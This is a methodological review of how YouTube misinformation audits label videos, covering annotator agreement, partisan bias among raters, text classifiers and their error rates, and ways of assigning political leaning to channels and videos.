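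For the remaining videos, the team used the majority label and merged the "science" and "irrelevant" labels into "other". The first author then labelled a random 600 of these videos. Compared with the first author's labels, the majority labels had a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.92. They matched this closely even though individual workers barely agreed with one another.

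The F1 score can be high despite a low kappa partly because kappa measures agreement between individual workers, while the F1 score is calculated from their majority labels. Suppose that 23% of videos are pseudoscience, as in the final dataset, that there are only two labels, and that each worker independently labels 78% of videos correctly. Kappa between these workers is only 0.24, but the majority of three is right for 88% of videos. Merging the science and irrelevant labels into "other" also contributes, because confusing the two lowers the three-label kappa but doesn't count as an error after the merge.

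The 600 videos were also easier to label than the original set, because they excluded the disputed ones. The first author supplied both the answers to the entrance test and the labels for the final check, so the check shows how well the workers had learned to agree with one person. The first author may well be right about flat-earth videos, but the check could not reveal a mistake passed on to the workers.

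A high overall score also does not guarantee good labels for the rare category. In the invented example, the majority vote is right for 88% of all videos, but about a third of the videos it labels as pseudoscience are not. Papadamou and colleagues do not say whether their 0.92 is for pseudoscience alone or an average over both labels. If it is an average, it mostly reflects the larger "other" category.

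Dropping disputed videos also makes it harder to judge a classifier trained and tested on the rest, because the test contains only videos on which at least two people agreed, while a real feed includes difficult ones too. Papadamou's classifier was 79% accurate on the remaining videos. If it did no better than a coin toss on the 13.8% that the team removed, its accuracy on the full set would be 75%. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* also excluded 116 disputed decisions out of 701, but it states that its accuracy figure covers only cases that people find decidable. Papadamou's team could have kept the 915 disputed videos as a separate test set and reported the accuracy on each set.

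### Election videos

Juneja's first two annotators still disagreed on 33.6% of 196 videos, or about 66, after several discussions. The codebook was not yet finished, so the figure shows how far two informed people can differ on political videos when the rules are still vague. Seven researchers, five of them with long experience of studying misinformation, then labelled further batches of 15 videos and discussed every one before the team settled its rules. The 33.6% is therefore not the error rate of the published labels.

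Juneja and colleagues give no kappa for the finished rules in their description of the labelling, so it is harder to say how well those rules worked. Two researchers labelled 1,196 videos by hand, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled 545 more. The team took more care with its workers than Papadamou's team had. Juneja's workers read worked examples, had to label three test videos without a mistake and had to write a reason for every label.

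At least two of the three workers agreed on 516 of the 545 videos, or 95%. Agreement was likely to be high even by chance, because more than 60% of those videos were irrelevant to the election. Workers who assigned labels at random, in the proportions of the final results, would have produced a majority on about 80% of videos. The workers did clearly better than chance, but only 26 of the 516 videos were labelled as supporting misinformation, so the 95% is weak evidence of how reliable those 26 labels are.

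Juneja's annotators were all on the left or centre-left. Whether this matters depends on how much annotators' politics affects labels in general, which researchers have mostly studied with news articles and politicians' statements.

### Fact-checkers and balanced crowds

Professional fact-checkers also disagree about labels. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three experienced fact-checkers researched 207 news articles, spending up to half an hour on each. Facebook's software had selected the articles, partly because they seemed likely to be false or misleading. The fact-checkers rated each article as true, misleading, false or impossible to tell.

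Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.38. The table compares their votes with those of Papadamou's workers. Papadamou and colleagues published only the share of videos for which all three workers chose different labels. The other two figures for those workers are estimates based on kappa and the assumption that the workers used each label about as often as it appears in the final dataset.

| | All three agree | Two agree | All differ | Fleiss' kappa |
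|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers, articles | 49% | 42% | 9% | 0.38 |
| Crowd workers, videos | about 28% | about 58% | 14% | 0.14 |

The two groups judged different material with different labels, so the comparison is rough. The fact-checkers agreed more, as one would expect of professionals who had half an hour instead of a few seconds, but they were unanimous on only half the articles. Allen and colleagues went through a trial batch with them and concluded that the disagreements were reasoned, not careless. The fact-checkers disagreed more on political articles, where the average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings was 0.56, compared with 0.69 on other subjects.

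The researchers then asked 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate the same articles from the headline and opening lines alone. They averaged the ratings within groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When the raters could see who had published the article, a group of eight matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another, and groups of 22 or more did better. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

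This comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the crowd was scored against the average of three fact-checkers, which is a steadier target than the individual fact-checkers who were compared with each other. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, avoided this by testing every group against one journalist whose ratings they had set aside. They used 368 articles, four journalists, and 18 liberal, 18 moderate and 18 conservative raters per article. Some raters only read the article. Others also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third group looked at links that others had submitted.

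Searching made a large difference. Even 54 raters who had only read the article could not together match the average of two journalists, while about 15 raters who had searched matched the average of three. Crowds can therefore replace experts under some conditions, but searching seems to be one of those conditions, and it takes time. Labelling videos would take longer still. A rater can judge a headline in half a minute, but finding a false claim twenty minutes into a video requires watching it, or at least reading the transcript. A video audit would need to pay crowd workers for that time.

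### Annotators' politics

Resnick and colleagues explain their results with a simple model:

judgment = truth + group offset + rater noise

Rater noise is the variation between people in the same group, caused for instance by tiredness. The group offset is the distance between the group's average view and the truth. Adding more people to the group reduces the noise but not the offset, so even a hundred annotators with the same politics can share a bias that a high kappa would not reveal.

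In the study, liberals and conservatives had different offsets. For the political articles from Facebook, the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.69 when raters only read the article and 0.81 when they searched for evidence. For the non-political articles, it was at least 0.90 in both cases.

Even if liberals' and conservatives' ratings correlate highly, they may give an audit different results. Suppose conservatives rated every article exactly one point less misleading than liberals did. The two sets of ratings would correlate perfectly, but an auditor who counted every article above a fixed score as misinformation would find a smaller share of it using the conservatives' ratings. Studies of annotators' politics would be more useful to auditors if they also reported how many items each group labels as misinformation.

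Both Allen's and Resnick's teams found that left-leaning raters agreed more with the professionals than right-leaning raters did. The left-leaning raters may have been better at the task, or the professionals may lean left too. Resnick and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. This makes it hard to settle a charge of bias by appealing to experts, because critics can make the same charge against them, and it is one reason to use politically balanced crowds. Allen and colleagues also found that a group made up only of Democrats did not match the fact-checkers significantly better than a balanced group of the same size.

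Other studies give a mixed picture:

- *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) had US workers check politicians' statements with a search engine. Agreement among them was low, and their backgrounds affected their judgments.
- *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) reviews earlier experiments and also reports a strong effect of political background. It adds that crowds and experts agree much better once researchers merge neighbouring grades of truthfulness, so many of the disagreements are about degree.
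- *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a doctoral thesis, found no significant effect of workers' party on their errors (p = 0.232), and no sign that they favoured statements from their own side. The party of the politician who had made the statement did have a significant effect.

The thesis is the most recent of these and the most reassuring about annotators, but its non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero. Its other finding may matter more in practice, because if annotators judge a statement differently depending on which party it comes from, balancing their politics will not fix the problem, since both sides may be doing this. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites a 2018 study in which trained coders used party labels as a shortcut when they judged political statements. Hiding the source would help with a written statement, but it is much harder with a video, since the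 annotator sees the speaker and the channel's logo, and annotators using Juneja's codebook are instructed to consider the channel's bias.

A crowd of annotators is likely to lean left unless researchers deliberately balance it, at least in the United States. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) describes two sets of labelled news sentences. In one, 44% of the annotators were on the left and 27% on the right. In the other, 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans.

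Juneja's annotators looked up people and events they didn't recognise, which, judging by Resnick's results, should have narrowed any partisan gap. A right-leaning team might still have made different judgement calls and labelled fewer videos as supporting misinformation, but nobody knows how many fewer. The researchers could find out with little effort by asking a few right-leaning annotators to relabel the 124 videos labelled as supporting misinformation and a sample of the others, where these are still available.

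### Keeping the disagreement

Reducing three labels to a majority vote discards how close the vote was, which is useful information because split votes mark the difficult cases. By the estimate above, about two thirds of the videos in Papadamou's final dataset had a two-to-one vote, but they look the same as the unanimous ones. Allen and colleagues used the ratings of 26 laypeople to predict whether fact-checkers would call an article true. The predictions were right for 83% of the articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% of the rest.

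Resnick and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always want to remove the differences between groups. If people disagree because of their values or experiences, that difference is a finding. *Voices in a Crowd* applies this idea by looking for clusters of annotators who see the same material in similar ways, instead of treating everyone outside the majority as mistaken.

Suppose an audit has a left-leaning panel and a right-leaning panel label the same 100 videos. The first marks 12 as misinformation and the second marks 7, with 6 in common. The auditor can report that 6% of the videos are misinformation according to both panels and 13% according to at least one. A reader who distrusts one of the panels can still use the lower figure.

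Counting only the videos that every panel labels as misinformation can miss false claims. If one panel believed that the earth was flat, the auditor would report that YouTube had no flat-earth misinformation, however many such videos it had. When there is strong evidence against a specific claim in a video, the auditor should go by the evidence, whatever labels the panels choose. Keeping the disagreement makes more sense for judgements on which annotators can legitimately differ, such as whether true footage of dumped ballots gives a misleading impression. An auditor can do both by publishing every annotator's label along with the final label and the evidence for it.

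Allen and colleagues warn against treating one fact-checker's ratings as the truth when training a classifier, because another competent fact-checker would have labelled many of the same articles differently.

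## Classifiers trained to find misinformation videos

A supervised classifier is trained to reproduce labels that people have assigned, so it reflects the annotators' codebook and habits and adds mistakes of its own. Between about 2019 and 2023, auditors with too many videos to label by hand usually built such a classifier themselves. Researchers have since turned to language models trained on huge amounts of general text, but many of the best-known figures about misinformation on YouTube still come from the earlier classifiers.

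### From a video to a probability

Most of these classifiers never process the picture or the sound. They use the text that YouTube stores with a video: the title and description (together called the snippet), the tags the uploader added, the transcript and the viewers' comments. Building one takes five steps:

1. The researchers collect videos that people have already labelled.
2. They turn the text into numbers. One method, TF-IDF, counts words and gives more weight to those that are frequent in one video but rare in the others, so that "ballot" matters more than "the". Another, fastText, represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts.
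3. A learning algorithm finds the weights that best reproduce the human labels.
4. The researchers choose a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the classifier flags a video.
5. They test it on labelled videos that they kept out of the training. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the videos into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until every part has been the test.

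The simplest algorithm for the third step is logistic regression, which calculates the probability that a video belongs to the category:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a number describing the video, each w is the weight the algorithm has learned for it, and b is a constant. The probability is 0.5 when the sum in the inner brackets is zero, and it approaches 1 as the sum increases and 0 as the sum decreases.

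### Faddoul's conspiracy classifier

Faddoul and colleagues began with 200 conspiracy videos, which they found in a book about such videos and on internet forums, and 200 randomly chosen YouTube videos from which they had removed anything conspiratorial. As the work went on, they added videos that the classifier had obviously got wrong, and ended with 542 conspiratorial and 568 other videos. Four modules each give a video a score:

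- **Transcript.** A fastText model scores the subtitles, whether the uploader or YouTube produced them.
- **Snippet.** A second model scores the title, description and tags.
- **Comments.** A third scores each of the top 200 comments, and the video gets the median.
- **Tone of the comments.** Perspective, a Google service, rates each comment on seven properties, such as toxicity, threat and incoherence. A logistic regression turns these ratings into one score.

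A final logistic regression combines the four scores. The team trained the modules on 60% of the videos and the regression on the other 40%, because modules do unrealistically well on videos they were trained on. They repeated this with 100 random splits and averaged the weights. The comments received 52% of the total weight and their tone another 12%, so nearly two thirds of the result depends on what viewers wrote. The snippet received 22% and the transcript, which records what people say in the video, only 14%.

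The classifier can flag a video that debunks the flat earth if believers argue in the comments. If the comments and snippet each score one unit above average for conspiracy, the transcript scores one unit below, and the tone is average, the weighted sum is 0.52 + 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.60. If b is close to zero, the classifier flags the video despite the transcript's below-average score.

Faddoul and colleagues then labelled 340 other videos by hand and found that the probabilities were about right. For example, around 70% of videos with a score of 0.7 were conspiratorial. At a threshold of 0.5, precision was 78% and recall was 86%. But they had picked the videos so that the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this choice largely determines both figures. With an even spread and perfectly accurate probabilities, the scores above 0.5 would average 0.75, so precision would be 75%, and recall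 would also be 75%.

In a real feed, most videos have nothing to do with conspiracies and score close to zero. If 600 of 10,000 recommendations score above 0.5 and three quarters of those are conspiratorial, the classifier finds 450. If 2% of the remaining 9,400 are conspiratorial, it misses 188 and recall is 71%. If 5% are, it misses 470 and recall is below half. The test could hardly distinguish 2% from 5%, because an even spread of scores puts only about 34 of its 340 videos below 0.1. Even if none of those 34 were conspiratorial, the true share among videos scoring that low could be as high as 10%.

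### The fall in conspiracy recommendations

The team ran the classifier on more than 8 million recommendations collected over 15 months. Every day, its software took the latest video from each of about 1,100 news and information channels, saved the first 20 recommendations beside it and kept the 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended most often. The software used no account or cookies, so the recommendations were not personalised.

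To estimate the share of recommendations that were conspiracy videos, the researchers weighted each flagged recommendation by its probability of being one, so a score of 0.7 counted as 0.7 of a conspiracy recommendation. This adjusts for false positives but not for conspiracy videos the classifier missed, so they think their estimates are probably too low. The share peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018 and briefly fell to 3% at the beginning of June 2019. When they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the peak was nearly 6%, and the share rose again after a low in May 2019.

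If the classifier missed the same fraction of conspiracy videos throughout, the measured level would be wrong but the percentage fall would be right. The fall is misleading only if the error rate changed, which the researchers could have checked by labelling a fresh sample from each period. Other evidence, which doesn't depend much on the classifier, shows that YouTube stopped recommending some of the worst offenders. Ten channels, including David Icke's, supplied more than 20% of the recommended conspiracies before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards.

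The later rise is less certain. After the policy change, five channels accounted for a quarter of conspiracy recommendations, up from less than 0.5%. They included Fox News and the Science Channel, and the researchers say most of the five mix legitimate videos with conspiratorial ones. A classifier trained on clear-cut examples is most likely to make mistakes on such channels. For example, a conventional documentary about the pyramids could score highly because viewers discuss aliens in the comments. Someone would have to watch a sample of the flagged videos from these five channels to find out how much of the rise was real.

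### Papadamou's network

Papadamou and colleagues used a neural network, which can combine its inputs in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. FastText turns each of four inputs (the snippet, tags, transcript and top 200 comments) into 300 numbers. Four layers then reduce these 1,200 numbers to 32, and an output layer turns those into a probability. The researchers trained the network on their crowd-labelled set of 1,325 pseudoscience videos and 4,409 others. Because pseudoscience was the smaller group, they used SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer category by blending similar real ones.

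The network was right for 76% of videos. Raising the threshold to 0.7, so that it flagged fewer videos, increased accuracy to 79%. A version built on BERT, a language model from Google, was right for 73%. But 77% of the videos were in the "other" category, so software that never flagged anything would have been right for 77%.

The network was slightly more useful than that comparison suggests. Papadamou and colleagues report a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 score of 0.74. Recall is identical to accuracy for every model they tested, which happens when researchers average over both categories and weight each by its size. These averages don't show the result for pseudoscience alone, but it can be estimated from them. If the network had correctly flagged 240 of the 1,325 pseudoscience videos and wrongly flagged 120 others, the results would match all four published figures. Its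 precision for pseudoscience would then be about two thirds and its recall about a fifth.

Some of those apparent misses may be mistakes in the labels, since the crowd workers often disagreed. If a video's label is wrong, a correct prediction by the network counts as an error.

The first author watched every video the network flagged during the audit and discarded the false positives. The researchers also checked a random 10% of the videos it had labelled "other", and 98% of those labels were correct. This suggests that the network missed less in the audit than in the cross-validation. The 2% error still matters because pseudoscience was rare. On the home page, 9.8% of the videos offered to an account with a pseudoscience history were pseudoscience, compared with 1.9% for a browser without an account. If 2% of the remaining videos in both cases were pseudoscience that the network missed,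 the true shares were about 11.6% and 3.9%, and the first was three times the second instead of five times.

Few videos are flagged, so reviewing them takes little work, and it removes false positives. The published shares are therefore more trustworthy than the network's accuracy would suggest, but they are minimum estimates because misinformation videos that the network missed are never reviewed.

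### Two published models and new labels

Tomlein's team needed a classifier for the recommendations and home-page videos it had not labelled by hand. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, it retrained two existing designs on its own labels and compared them. One was Papadamou's network, and the other came from *Towards Automatic Detection of Misinformation in Online Medical Videos*, by Hou, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2019). Hou's model is a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates two categories. It uses a video's language, its sound and figures such as views and likes. In the 2019 study, which used 250 hand-labelled videos about prostate cancer, it was about 74% accurate. Tomlein's team had not collected sound or tags, so it left the sound out of Hou's model and the tags out of Papadamou's.

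Hou's model performed reasonably well when it only had to separate promoting from debunking videos. When the team included neutral videos, fewer than half of the videos the model flagged as promoting misinformation did so. Papadamou's network reached a precision of 0.68.

Adding neutral videos would have lowered the precision of Hou's model even if they were no harder to classify than the debunking videos. Among the hand-labelled videos, 244 promoted misinformation, 628 debunked it and about 2,000 were neutral. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of the promoting videos and wrongly flags 9% of all others. Without the neutral videos, it makes 146 correct flags and 57 wrong ones, a precision of 72%. With them, the wrong flags rise to 238 and precision drops to 38%, although the classifier's error rates have not changed. Hou and colleagues had built their model to tell bad medical advice from good,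 whereas an auditor has the harder job of finding a few misinformation videos among music, news and cookery.

Papadamou's network performed better, even though videos promoting misinformation were much rarer in Tomlein's data than pseudoscience videos were in the network's original training set. This is probably partly because the network now learned from labels made by trained annotators.

The team trained a classifier based on Papadamou's design to distinguish promoting, debunking and neutral videos. Its accuracy was 0.82 on 2,622 videos. In the unlabelled material, it labelled 56% of the top-ten recommendations as debunking, whereas annotators had given that label to only 19% of the ones they coded. The two sets came from different points in the test, so their shares of debunking videos could differ. But the hand-labelled lists included those saved after the accounts had watched 40 debunking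 videos, when debunking recommendations should have been most common. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to classifier error that was not apparent from the accuracy of 0.82.

### The 431 election videos

Juneja and colleagues tried several algorithms and many combinations of inputs. Views, likes and similar statistics were nearly useless as inputs, giving an accuracy of 38%. A support vector machine using the snippet, transcript and tags reached 71%, and adding the channel's political leaning raised this to 74%. The final version, which dropped the transcript and used SMOTE and additional training videos, was 91% accurate.

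How impressive an accuracy is depends on how common the largest category is:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy if every video got the commonest label | Share of misinformation in the labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadamou and colleagues | 79% | 77% | 23% |
| Papadamou's design, retrained by Tomlein's team | 82% | about 69% | about 8% |
| Juneja and colleagues | 91% | 65% | 7% |

Juneja's classifier has the largest advantage over this baseline. Of the 1,741 hand-labelled videos, 1,132 were irrelevant to the election, so the classifier must have learned to do much more than label every video irrelevant. But only 124 videos supported misinformation, and a classifier that got all 124 wrong and everything else right would be 93% accurate. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how well the classifier identifies videos that support misinformation, the category the audit was about.

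The F1 score of 0.90 that Juneja and colleagues report is more reassuring. Their figures for the weaker models suggest that they averaged it equally over the four labels. If so, the F1 score for supporting videos must be at least 0.60, because a lower score would pull the average below 0.90 even if the other three were perfect. The reported score could still be inflated by the use of SMOTE. If researchers create the artificial examples before they set the test videos aside, blends of the test videos get into the training data and the results look too good. Papadamou's team avoided this by applying SMOTE only to the training part of each fold. Juneja and colleagues don't say in their description of the classifier whether they did the same.

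These doubts matter for the 431 videos, out of about 47,000, that are labelled in the final data as supporting election misinformation. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of the videos that did not support misinformation, about 230 of the 431 labels would be wrong, more than half. At 0.1%, about 47 would be wrong. Among the 1,617 hand-labelled videos that did not support misinformation, those rates correspond to eight mistakes and one or two mistakes, so how far the 431 labels can be trusted depends on a handful of test videos.

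The lower rate may be closer to the truth. Many of the irrelevant videos in the hand-labelled set were ones that Twitter users had shared while arguing about election fraud, so they were probably harder to tell apart from misinformation than the music and sport in an ordinary feed. The classifier may also have missed some supporting videos, which would make 431 too low. The researchers could have settled much of this by reviewing the flagged videos, as Papadamou's team did. Reviewing all 431 would have taken about 72 hours at ten minutes each.

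### Why classifiers make the same mistakes

The classifiers are much better at recognising a video's topic than its stance. In Faddoul's data, typical words in the snippets of conspiracy videos were "hoax", "truth" and "illuminati", but a video debunking the moon-landing hoax uses the word "hoax" too. Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier sometimes flagged debunking videos. Their non-conspiracy training examples were mostly random YouTube videos, whose comments contained words such as "cute", "game" and "food". A classifier can tell conspiracy videos from these by subject alone. This error could make an audit unfair to YouTube, since replacing conspiracy videos with debunking ones might barely change the measured share of conspiracy videos. The obvious remedy is to include plenty of debunking videos in the training set under their own label, as Tomlein's team did.

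The choice of training videos may also explain why Faddoul's classifier relied so heavily on comments, while Papadamou's hardly benefited from them. With comments as its only input, Papadamou's network had an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.67 for a classifier that never flags anything. Tags alone gave 0.72 and all four inputs together 0.74. Comments distinguish a flat-earth video from one on an unrelated subject much more easily than from an astronomer's reply. Papadamou's team had collected its videos by searching for the disputed topics, so many of the "other" videos probably attracted comments on the same subjects as the pseudoscience did.

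People can also manipulate comments. Papadamou and colleagues cite a classifier for COVID-19 misinformation by Serrano and colleagues that was 89.4% accurate using mainly comments and titles. They object that someone could change how it classifies a video just by posting comments. The objection also applies to their own network, though less strongly. Faddoul's team's analysis excluded videos with comments switched off, and conspiracy videos were more likely than average to have them off. Juneja's team ignored comments altogether, which seems the safest choice for political videos, because opponents often post many of the comments under a factual report.

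A classifier can also learn to recognise a channel instead of a claim. Uploaders tend to reuse the same tags, slogans and links in every description, and these identify the channel whatever the video is about. Juneja's classifier took the channel's political leaning as an input. This improved its accuracy slightly, but the same words could get different labels depending on who uploaded them. The same problem arises when annotators consider a channel's bias.

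Ordinary tests rarely reveal that a classifier has merely memorised channels. Faddoul's team split its training videos at random, so videos from one channel could be in both the training and test sets, and a classifier that had memorised the channel would do well. A stricter test puts all of a channel's videos in the same set. The score will usually be lower, but it better indicates how the classifier will perform on channels absent from its training data, which make up much of any large feed.

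Faddoul and colleagues also describe their training examples as "clear-cut", and Papadamou's team removed the videos on which its crowd workers all disagreed. Leaving out difficult videos makes the labels more reliable, but the classifier then gets no examples of the cases where auditors most need help. The probabilities it gives for a half-true documentary are little more than a guess based on the video's vocabulary.

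Classifiers also become outdated as the subjects of videos change, a problem known as concept drift. Faddoul's team found no recommended conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus in early 2020, although YouTube had many, and credited the company with targeting the subject. That may be right, but the classifier was trained on older conspiracies and may have missed videos about the new one unless they also used familiar words such as "hoax". Papadamou's team collected its training videos in August 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was in wide use, and repeated part of its audit in April and May 2021, when vaccination was under way in many countries. It found little change for most topics. Watching the flagged videos could not reveal new kinds of claim that the classifier missed, so an auditor who repeats a measurement needs to label a new random sample each time.

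### What has replaced them

Later researchers could start with a model that had already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text, instead of training a classifier on a few thousand videos alone. One such model is RoBERTa, a descendant of BERT, which researchers only need to fine-tune, or adjust with labelled examples. Large language models can label a video from written instructions without any examples, which is called zero-shot labelling.

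Both methods still produce false positives. *Evaluating AI capabilities in detecting conspiracy theories on YouTube* (La Rocca, Corso and Pierri, 2025) compared openly available language models with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on thousands of labelled YouTube videos. Without examples, the text-based models found most of the conspiracy videos but also flagged many others. Models that could also process images did worse than text-only models. On a separate set of unlabelled videos, RoBERTa performed close to the level of much larger models, so fine-tuning a small model still makes sense for an auditor who has good labels and a lot of videos.

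*Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) made a similar comparison on videos about subjects such as Bigfoot and UFOs. It tested the models on both balanced and unbalanced sets of videos. The unbalanced test is more useful to an auditor because conspiracy videos are rare in most feeds.

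## Assigning a political leaning to a channel or a video

An auditor who wants to know whether a recommender favours one political side needs to label each video's political leaning. The label can be a category, such as "libertarian", or a score on a left-to-right scale. Disputes about leaning are harder to settle than disputes about misinformation, because an annotator can't look up how far to the right a podcast is in the way they can look up whether officials rigged an election.

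To assign a political leaning, researchers mainly sort channels by hand, infer a video's leaning from the people who share it, or train a classifier on text such as titles. These methods measure different things, so the same video can count as left-wing in one audit and right-wing in another.

### Sorting channels by hand

Labelling channels instead of videos saves a great deal of work. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, covered 330,925 videos with labels for 349 channels. They wanted to test the idea of a "radicalisation pipeline", in which viewers move step by step from mild political videos to extreme ones. They looked for three communities that critics had linked to it:

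- **The Intellectual Dark Web (I.D.W.)** consists of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views.
- **The Alt-lite** consists of nationalists who deny being white supremacists but often flirt with white supremacist ideas.
- **The Alt-right** openly supports such ideas, for instance a state for white people only.

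They added 68 media channels, such as Vox and *Wired*, for comparison.

Two of the researchers inspected each candidate channel, watched at least five minutes of it and could search the web for its creator. They reserved "Alt-right" for the most extreme channels and labelled borderline I.D.W. channels Alt-lite. They agreed on 76% of channels and discussed the rest. This agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.67 if they used the four possible answers (one of the three communities, or none) about equally often.

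In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) found these categories too narrow and made their own. They chose 816 channels, most with over 10,000 subscribers, that devoted more than 30% of their content to US politics or culture. The two authors and a volunteer each marked a channel as left, centre or right and could give it up to four of 18 tags, such as "Socialist", "Partisan Right" or "White Identitarian". A tag counted if at least two of the three chose it. Ledwich and Zaitsev then merged the tags into 13 groups and put the remaining channels under "Unclassified". On average, each labeller watched just over 60 hours of video, or four to five minutes per channel.

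The two schemes put some well-known channels in quite different places:

| Channel | Ribeiro and colleagues | Ledwich and Zaitsev |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Rogan | I.D.W. | Anti-SJW (critics of "social justice warriors") |
| Ben Shapiro | I.D.W. | Religious Conservative |
| Sargon of Akkad | Alt-lite | Anti-SJW |
| Steven Crowder | Alt-lite | Provocateur |
| Stefan Molyneux | Alt-lite | White Identitarian |

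The label given to a single channel can change the results. Molyneux's channel had 193 million views, while the 16 most popular Alt-right channels had about 274 million between them. If Ribeiro's team had put Molyneux under Alt-right, that category's audience would have looked far larger.

The labellers also had to make political judgements when they wrote the definitions. Ledwich and Zaitsev's examples of conspiracy theories include QAnon, the claim that the moon landings were faked, and the claim that Trump colluded with Russia to win the election. Many Democrats would object to the last example. Ledwich and Zaitsev's "Unclassified" group contains both TED, which publishes educational talks, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, so a recommendation from one to the other would stay within the same group.

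A channel label also covers every video the channel has posted. The Golden One, one of the most popular Alt-right channels in Ribeiro's data, began with videos about exercise and computer games. Anyone who commented on one of those early videos is counted as having commented on Alt-right content.

### Why two audits of YouTube reached opposite conclusions

Ribeiro and colleagues reported finding strong evidence of radicalisation among YouTube users. Four months later, Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube's recommender steers viewers away from extreme videos. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) still presents the two audits as conflicting.

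The studies disagree mostly because they collected different data. Ribeiro's main evidence was 72 million comments. Among the channels in the study, about 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on I.D.W. or Alt-lite videos. No more than 6% had started with the media channels. This suggests that people moved towards the Alt-right, but it doesn't show why. They could have followed a recommendation, a friend's link or their own curiosity. Ledwich and Zaitsev didn't collect comments. They objected that few viewers comment and that a comment can be hostile. Ribeiro's team had checked 900 random comments and found only five that criticised the video.

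Both teams also recorded the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a video, and got much the same results. In Ribeiro's data, 0.13% of the video recommendations from Alt-lite channels and 0.03% of those from I.D.W. channels were for Alt-right channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev found almost no recommendations of White Identitarian channels. Ribeiro's team found a higher figure, 3.4% from Alt-lite to Alt-right, only for the related channels that YouTube listed on a channel's own page, which Ledwich and Zaitsev did not analyse. A simulated viewer who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed up to five of these related-channel links reached an Alt-right channel about one time in 25. Ribeiro and colleagues said that their data did not support "bold claims" about the algorithm.

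Neither Ledwich and Zaitsev nor Ribeiro's team used accounts with a viewing history. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, argues that Ledwich and Zaitsev's findings therefore apply only to new, anonymous viewers. Ledwich and Zaitsev had thought it unlikely that YouTube treats logged-in users very differently, but adapting to the user is the main purpose of a recommender. McCann's objection applies equally to Ribeiro's recommendation data.

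The categories contributed to the disagreement partly by determining what counted as a step towards extremism. Ribeiro's scheme puts Rogan in the I.D.W. and Sargon of Akkad in the Alt-lite, so a recommendation from Rogan to Sargon takes the viewer from one community to the other. In Ledwich and Zaitsev's scheme both have the tag "Anti-SJW", so the same recommendation may not count as a step. Such cases matter because 23% of the channel recommendations from the I.D.W. led to the Alt-lite.

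They also affected how the researchers described the groups that gained most. Ledwich and Zaitsev report that YouTube favours "mainstream" channels, but two of those groups are Partisan Left, which includes CNN and The Young Turks, and Partisan Right, which includes Fox News. They define both groups as channels that criticise only the other party. They could have used the same data to report that YouTube directs viewers towards partisan channels.

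Ledwich and Zaitsev stored Ribeiro's label for each channel that was in both studies. Recalculating the recommendations between those channels with Ribeiro's labels would show how much the choice of categories matters, separately from differences in the data.

Later evidence from real viewers partly supports each side. Chen and colleagues concluded that exposure to extremist channels comes mainly from resentful users seeking them out, not from recommendations. But they also found that YouTube recommends more videos from these channels to these users while they are already watching one.

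### Scoring a video by its audience

Hand-made lists cover only a small part of YouTube. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 sock puppets, which came across about 400,000 different videos from 120,000 channels. To score this many videos, they used data from Twitter:

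1. They collected tweets that mentioned the video.
2. They checked which "landmarks" the authors of those tweets followed. Landmarks are well-known partisans who are clearly on the left or the right.
3. They counted the left-wing landmarks (L) and the right-wing ones (R).
4. They calculated slant = (R − L) / (R + L), which runs from −1 to +1.

If the people tweeting a video follow 30 right-wing landmarks and 10 left-wing ones, its slant is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or +0.5. The researchers labelled videos from +0.2 to +0.6 "right" and anything higher "very right", with matching groups on the left. The method assumes that people mostly follow politicians they agree with and share videos they like. The second assumption is weaker because people also share videos to mock them.

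The researchers scored a video only if it had more than 12 landmarks. With 13, the score is still unstable, because switching one landmark from right to left can change the label. Eight on the right and five on the left give +0.23, which is "right", while seven and six give +0.08, which is "centre". The rule as they describe it also counts landmarks rather than Twitter users, so one user who follows 13 politicians could apparently decide a video's score.

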